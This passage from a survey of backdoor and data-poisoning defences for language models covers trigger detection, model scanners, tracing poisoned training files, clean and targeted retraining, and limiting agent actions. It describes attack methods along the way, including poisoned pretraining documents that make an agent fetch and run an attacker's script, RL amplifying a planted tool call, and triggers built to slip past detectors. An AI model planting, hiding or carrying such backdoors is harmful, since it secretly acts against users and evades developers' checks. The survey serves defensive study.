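Raghuram and colleagues propose a defence that counts words. They assume that the team has the fine-tuning data and that the trigger is a word or phrase the attacker inserted into the examples. Such a trigger will appear unusually often with the attacker's label.

In one of their attacks, 181 favourable film reviews contained the trigger phrase. Suppose one of its words also appears in five clean favourable reviews and five clean unfavourable ones. It then occurs in 191 reviews, 186 of them favourable. If the word were unrelated to the label and half of all reviews were favourable, the expected number would be about 96, with a standard deviation of about 7, so 186 is 13 standard deviations too high. Ordinary words like "wonderful" also appear mostly in favourable reviews, so someone has to check the flagged words. Raghuram and colleagues conclude that the method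 effectively detects these attacks and identifies the trigger words, but their study covers only inserted words and phrases in sentiment classification.

Checking for wrong labels doesn't detect attacks that use correct ones, but those attacks require more poisoned examples. Raghuram and colleagues usually poisoned 5% of one class when the labels were correct, and 0.2% to 0.5% when they were wrong. With wrong labels, the attacker in the example above might need only ten poisoned reviews. The suspicious word would then appear in 15 favourable reviews out of 20, about two standard deviations above the expected number, and in a vocabulary of thousands of words, many harmless ones would score as high. Word counts therefore complement label checks, because they work best against the correctly labelled attacks that label checks tend to miss.

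Neither works well on the data for a general assistant, where most answers are free text with no label to count. Kim and Lee make this objection to an earlier method that removes words strongly linked to one label. A topic trigger is even harder to find, because clean examples about the topic contain the same names and the poisoned examples differ only in tone. If the trigger is the length of the input, there is no word to find.

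The poisoned documents in *Agentic Backdoors* were ordinary prose in up to 50 styles, such as manual pages, forum answers and notes on changes to a program. Each mentioned in passing that a certain kind of file path calls for a certain command. The paper argues that a filter would have to catch nearly all of them, because so few are enough. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents and a filter removes 90%, 250 remain, the number Souly and colleagues needed to make a model write gibberish. A team also can't clear a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) warns that such an audit may miss a backdoor that appears only after the batch is mixed with other data.

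A team can also filter what users send to the finished model. Kim and Lee tested ONION, which deletes improbable words, on a Llama 2 model with backdoors that made it insult the user. ONION cut the success rate of a rare-word trigger from 83.5% to 29.4%. With a fixed sentence as the trigger, the rate fell only from 96.3% to 80.6%, and with an unusual sentence structure, from 96.3% to 86.6%. Every word in the sentence and structure triggers is plausible in context, so ONION leaves most of the trigger in place.

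### Checking the finished model

Someone who downloads a model usually gets no training data and has to examine the model itself. The American intelligence research agency IARPA began funding work on this problem in 2020 through its TrojAI programme. Research teams wrote detection programs, and evaluators ran them on hidden test models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches.

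Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the team had a reference set of other models for comparison. In large models, the weight changes that make up a backdoor are too slight to stand out.

Trigger inversion works backwards from a bad answer to an input that would produce it. For a suspected target answer y*, a program looks for a short text δ that minimises

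L(δ) = −(1/N) Σ log p(y* | x with δ added)

over N ordinary inputs x. If a few tokens can force the same answer from almost any input, the model is suspect. Trying every possibility is out of the question. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ different three-token strings, and at 1,000 tests a second it would take over 30,000 years to try them all. Programs can instead use gradients to pick promising tokens. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew, although it needs far more computing power than weight analysis.

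A search for a backdoor can succeed on a model that nobody has tampered with. Models pick up accidental shortcuts from their training data, such as a link between cows and grassy backgrounds, and an attacker can exploit these "natural Trojans" too. Finding one is useful because the owner would want to fix it, but it doesn't show that the publisher is dishonest. Detection methods also transferred poorly between fields, so a detector for image classifiers needed a lot of new work before it could handle text.

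Reese and colleagues say that traditional detection is obsolete for large language models and requires too much computation, because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be abstract ideas or the state of a conversation. Newer attacks give some support to this view. Help Net Security reports that published defences failed to flag most of the image classifiers with the BadBone backdoor. Its article *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) adds that three representative defences either failed against the input-length trigger or caught it by accident.

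Microsoft announced a scanner for open language models in February 2026 that narrows the search. According to The Hacker News, it relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, picks out suspicious pieces and gives each a score based on three signals:

- The model's attention focuses on the trigger in isolation from the rest of the prompt.
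- The output becomes much less random when the trigger is present.
- Partial or approximate versions of the trigger also work.

The result is a ranked list of possible triggers, and the team doesn't need to know the target behaviour or train anything.

To illustrate the second signal, suppose a model answering an ordinary question gives its most likely first word a probability of 20% and spreads the rest over hundreds of others. If a trigger makes it recite a fixed sentence, the first word of that sentence might get 99%. The signal would be weak for a backdoor that slants answers about a politician, because the model's answers could still be worded in many ways. Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors with deterministic outputs. The scanner also needs the model's files, so it can't be used on commercial models available only over the internet.

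The third signal doesn't hold for every backdoor. In Raghuram and colleagues' tests, one word of a three-word trigger had little effect, which they note could hinder a search that builds the trigger one word at a time. Synonyms were much more effective at activating the backdoor. A scanner is therefore more likely to succeed if it starts from whole memorised phrases, as Microsoft's does, than if it builds a phrase word by word. Starting from memorised phrases doesn't help when the trigger is the length of the input, because there is no phrase to memorise.

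A team may know which bad behaviour it fears but not what would trigger it. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this problem for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They trained steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a model's internal values to push it towards a behaviour. They then compared each vector with known internal features of the model, hoping that the closest features would describe the trigger. This worked on models with simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

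A team that uses prompt tuning has to run these checks with the soft prompt loaded, because the backdoor may be in the soft prompt rather than in the frozen model.

### Tracing a bad answer to its source

A backdoor is much easier to find once it has caused harm, because the team has an example of the bad behaviour and perhaps of the trigger. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* describes CodeTracer, a system from the University of Louisville and the University of North Texas. CodeTracer takes insecure code that a model has written and looks for the training examples that taught the model to write it.

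First, a language model summarises what makes the code unsafe, ignoring details such as variable names. A search program then finds the 500 training files whose logic is most similar. Finally, the language model compares each file with the summary and decides whether the file contains the same flaw.

The researchers hid a small number of poisoned examples among more than a million Python files. CodeTracer missed fewer than 3% of the poisoned examples, and removing the files it traced cut the attack success rate almost to zero. Each search took about 47 seconds and cost roughly a third of a dollar. CodeTracer remained accurate with eight million clean files. It still missed only a few per cent of poisoned examples when attackers padded the malicious code with filler or added comments meant to mislead the language model.

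These are strong results, but the test covered only three kinds of unsafe code, all common in ordinary programs. Help Net Security points out that a low false-alarm rate is weak evidence unless the clean files include plenty of similar code. In a real collection, many programmers will have made the same mistake without bad intent, and the tool would have to tell their files from the attacker's. This matters more for finding out who planted the backdoor than for cleaning the data.

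CodeTracer also relies on poisoned examples resembling the harm they cause. That assumption is reasonable for insecure code, but it would not hold for the number lists that taught a model to answer in German, since those lists contained no German. The method also requires the team to still have the training data.

### Whether clean training removes a backdoor

Further training with the ordinary loss isn't guaranteed to remove a backdoor that the developer can't find. In the toy classifier for film reviews, the loss on clean examples doesn't depend on b, the influence of the trigger, so training on them leaves b unchanged.

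A backdoor in a real model can still weaken through catastrophic forgetting. Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step to discourage extreme values, but this effect is small. If each step multiplies b by 0.999999, b loses only 1% of its value over 10,000 steps.

Souly and colleagues measured the gradual decline on Pythia. They poisoned the model until a language-switch trigger worked nearly every time, then continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a pace that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier data, even though all three mixtures had produced an almost perfect backdoor. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. A backdoor's initial success rate is thus a poor guide to how long it will last. Because they had tested only three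 mixtures, the team declined to say what makes a backdoor durable.

This was more training of the same kind and was not meant to make the model safe. The best-known work on safety training, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), found that backdoors the researchers had deliberately trained into models survived safety training. *Agentic Backdoors* cites that result and notes its main limitation for judging the threat from outsiders, which is that the attacker must be able to tamper with a model after pretraining.

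*Agentic Backdoors*, by researchers at Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere, tested an attacker who can only add documents to the pretraining data. The team trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used clean instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The attacker could replace the script at any time, so one fixed command could do many kinds of damage.

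The team tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters in text attached to the user's request, such as a log excerpt. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's computers. These are the average attack success rates for the largest model.

| Trigger | After instruction tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
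|---|---|---|---|
| File path with the company's name | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| String of rare characters | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The team ran the agent 32 times on each prompt and counted a success if at least one run produced the command. The paper defends this by saying that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. But 92.7% is not the chance that any one run goes wrong. If every prompt were equally risky and q were the chance per run, then

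1 − (1 − q)³² = 0.927

and q would be about 8%. If instead the agent always produced the command on some prompts and never on the rest, the chance per run would be 92.7% on average. The true figure can lie anywhere between these two. Even 8% is high for a command that hands over a user's computer.

Clean models never produced the command, with or without a trigger, so the poisoned documents were the cause. The backdoor worked equally well on file paths that were not in the poisoned data. After the last stage, the path trigger succeeded 13.1% of the time on the smallest model, 51.9% on the middle one and 92.7% on the largest. If that trend continued, large commercial models would be at least as exposed, but the team lacked the resources to test this.

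The attack's success depended heavily on how the attacker wrote the documents. Documents that stated the rule as a fact produced the 92.7% success rate. When the documents instead showed example conversations in which an assistant gave the harmful command, the final success rate was only 3.2% with the path trigger and zero with the rare characters. The paper suggests that clean conversations can overwrite a habit of answering in a certain way but don't contradict a fact that the model has read about file paths. That is plausible, though the weaker backdoors may also have been weak from the start. The team could not easily check this because a base model hasn't yet been trained on the conversation format in which an agent gives commands, so every model had a low attack success rate after pretraining.

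The backdoor became visible only after instruction tuning on clean data had taught the model to act as an agent, so testing a base model before adapting it could miss a backdoor like this one. The later stages left the backdoor almost unchanged.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, describes an attack on two agent models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5. Poisoned instruction-tuning examples taught them to call a tool that the attacker controlled. After instruction tuning, the attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, which someone running an ordinary test would have dismissed as noise. But the tool always returned the right answer, so calling it earned more reward than attempting the task. After clean reinforcement learning, the attack success rate was 40% to 98% on inputs like those in training and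 13% to 30% on other tests.

Even a tendency this small can grow, because reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when they earn more than the average reward. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the model solves 30% of its tasks unaided and calls the tool in 0.2% of attempts. The average reward is then about 0.30, while a tool call always earns 1, so every call makes further calls more likely. In 10,000 attempts, the model would have about 20 such calls to learn from. The attacker didn't have to change the training program, the tasks or the rewards.

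The tool's answers during training could also give the model a bias, such as a preference for one brand, that remained even when the finished model didn't use the tool. When language models searched for evidence of the attack, only 4.5% of their alarms were correct. Zhang recommends monitoring how a model behaves during and after reinforcement learning. A team that approves a model after instruction tuning and then tests only its abilities would miss this attack.

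Clean training sometimes weakens a backdoor. Full fine-tuning weakened several of the backdoors that prompt tuning had left intact in LLaMA, and the input-length trigger worked only about 40% of the time after training on another task. But the results vary so much between backdoors that a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't count on clean training.

### Training that is meant to remove backdoors

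Some methods try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Two of the most successful plant a second backdoor and then remove both.

Kim and Lee's version, MB-Defense, is for a developer whose instruction data may contain poison. The developer adds four made-up triggers, each to 1% of the examples, and pairs them with strings of random words. Training on this mixture should lead the model to handle all triggers, known and unknown, in a similar way. In a second stage, the developer trains the model on 128 clean examples that somebody has checked by hand, with and without the made-up triggers. The loss combines the usual one with a term

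R = log σ( p(y | x_d) / p(y_d | x_d) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), x_d is an instruction with one of the developer's triggers, y is the proper answer and y_d is the string of random words. When the random words are far more likely than the proper answer, the ratio is near zero and R is about −0.69. When the proper answer is five times as likely, R is about −0.007. Training pushes R up towards zero, which teaches the model to ignore the developer's triggers. If the attacker's trigger works through the same internal features, the model should learn to ignore that as well.

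Kim and Lee tested this against backdoors that made the model answer rudely. They poisoned 20% of the training data, far more than an outsider could normally supply. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In fine-mixing, the defender replaces half of the model's weights with those of a clean model, then trains the mixed model on clean data.

| Trigger | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-mixing | MB-Defense |
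|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 83.5% | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| Fixed sentence | 96.3% | 91.3% | 41.3% | 0.5% |
| Unusual sentence structure | 96.3% | 94.5% | 80.3% | 0% |
| Wording by GPT-4o | 83.5% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0% |

Clean fine-tuning removed only the last backdoor, which was triggered by the style of instructions that GPT-4o had rewritten. Well-written ordinary instructions may resemble these, in which case the clean examples would have trained the model to respond normally to the trigger style. The poisoned model's accuracy on clean inputs supports this explanation. It was 42.2%, compared with 57.8% for an untampered model, so some ordinary instructions probably triggered the backdoor too.

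MB-Defense also reduced all four success rates to 0.5% or less on Qwen3-8B, but the defended models followed only 77% to 81% of ordinary instructions correctly, compared with 90% for an untampered model. Part of that loss came from the poisoning, since the poisoned models scored 78% to 85% without the defense. On Llama 2, the defended models scored within about 6 points of the untampered one. The test had only 218 instructions, so a true success rate of a little over 1% could still produce a result of zero.

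Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, start from a finished model that somebody else may have poisoned. Their method, Locphylax, first trains the model to give a fixed, harmless answer to two triggers that the defender chooses. An extra term in the loss pulls the model's representations of these triggers together in its last layer. In their tests, the attacker's unknown trigger moved into the same cluster, and the model began to give the harmless answer to it too. A second round of training then replaced the harmless answer with normal ones.

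They tested three types of trigger (a word, a phrase and a longer text) on three models, using a film-review task. These are the average attack success rates.

| Model | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-mixing | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 27.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 9.4% | 4.4% |

Accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changed. Clean fine-tuning had a wide range of effects that the averages do not show. On Mistral, it cut the one-word trigger's success rate from 90.2% to 1.6%, but the longest trigger still worked every time.

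Removing parts of a model has been less effective. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) deleted attention heads that seemed unimportant for clean inputs. Attention heads are the units that combine information from different positions in a text. They tested six ways of choosing the heads on BERT. With a sentence-structure trigger, the model still mislabelled 31.7% of hostile reviews after the best kind of pruning, compared with 41.7% after clean fine-tuning and 33.4% after fine-tuning with a higher learning rate. With a writing-style trigger, the rates were 28.1% after the best pruning and 28.2% with the higher learning rate. Some of these errors would be ordinary mistakes on awkwardly rewritten text, but pruning was barely better than raising the learning rate.

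MB-Defense and Locphylax worked much better than clean training, and their results show that a defender doesn't always need to know the trigger. But the tests favoured the defences in some ways. Most of the triggers were text added to the input, like the defender's own, and it is uncertain whether a trigger such as a topic or an input length would end up in the same cluster. An attacker who expected such a defence could also try to train a backdoor that stays separate from others. The researchers could measure success only because they had planted the backdoors themselves. A company that runs Locphylax on a downloaded model has no known trigger to test, so it can't know whether the attack's success rate is now 3%, still 95%, or was always zero.

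Reese and colleagues reach a similar conclusion after several years of work on removing backdoors. Their methods reduced the threat, but they consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance.

### Combining defences

In five sets of experiments, Li and colleagues paired attacks from one phase (before, during or after fine-tuning) with defences from another. A defence from a single phase rarely worked against attacks from the others. How well a defence worked also depended on the model's design and on whether the model had already had safety training.

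A company could, for instance, use MB-Defense during instruction tuning and then attach a stranger's adapter or soft prompt. The defence would have acted only on the earlier data, not on the new file. Li and colleagues list how to combine defences from different phases as an open problem, so there is no tested method yet.

Keeping records takes little effort and makes most of the other measures possible. For every model, adapter, soft prompt, dataset and chat template, a team can record where it came from, which version it is and who approved it. The team can also record a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, and check it later to see whether the file has changed. This check would have exposed the change when an attacker replaced harmless chat templates on Hugging Face with malicious ones. Help Net Security also advises companies to ask model suppliers what control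 they have over their training data and what they do to detect poisoning.

If a supplier says that a model is an adapted version of a public one, the buyer can subtract the public weights from the supplied ones. If the supplier claims to have merged a LoRA adapter of rank 16 into certain layers, the difference in those layers should be a matrix of rank 16 or less, apart from rounding errors, and everywhere else it should be zero. Any other difference means that the supplier's description is incomplete. A matching difference doesn't prove that the adapter is safe, because the adapter can contain a backdoor. *Watch the Weights* (2025) tries to discover what behaviours fine-tuning has added, using only the fine-tuned model and its base. Either comparison will miss a backdoor in the base model or in a soft prompt.

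The most dependable protection is to restrict what a model can do, since this doesn't require anyone to find the backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors* calls monitoring an agent's actions the more practical defence, because the agent must eventually issue a command whatever the trigger was. A team can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and give it only the permissions its task requires. The team can also allow only commands on an approved list, ask a person to confirm risky ones, or have a separate program check each command before it runs. For example, an agent without internet access can't download the attacker's script, even if the backdoor makes it try.

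Monitoring also helps with rare triggers. If a trigger appears in one of every million requests, a system that handles ten million requests a month would receive it about ten times a month. A log of the system's actions would then give investigators examples that no realistic test could have produced.

Restrictions on actions protect less well against harmful answers, because a spam filter that lets a dangerous email through or an assistant that slants its answers about a politician is doing something it has permission to do. To check a classifier, a team can compare a sample of its decisions with those of a second model from an unrelated source, which is unlikely to have the same backdoor. To find slanted answers, a team has to first suspect a particular subject, then ask many questions about it and compare the answers with another model's.
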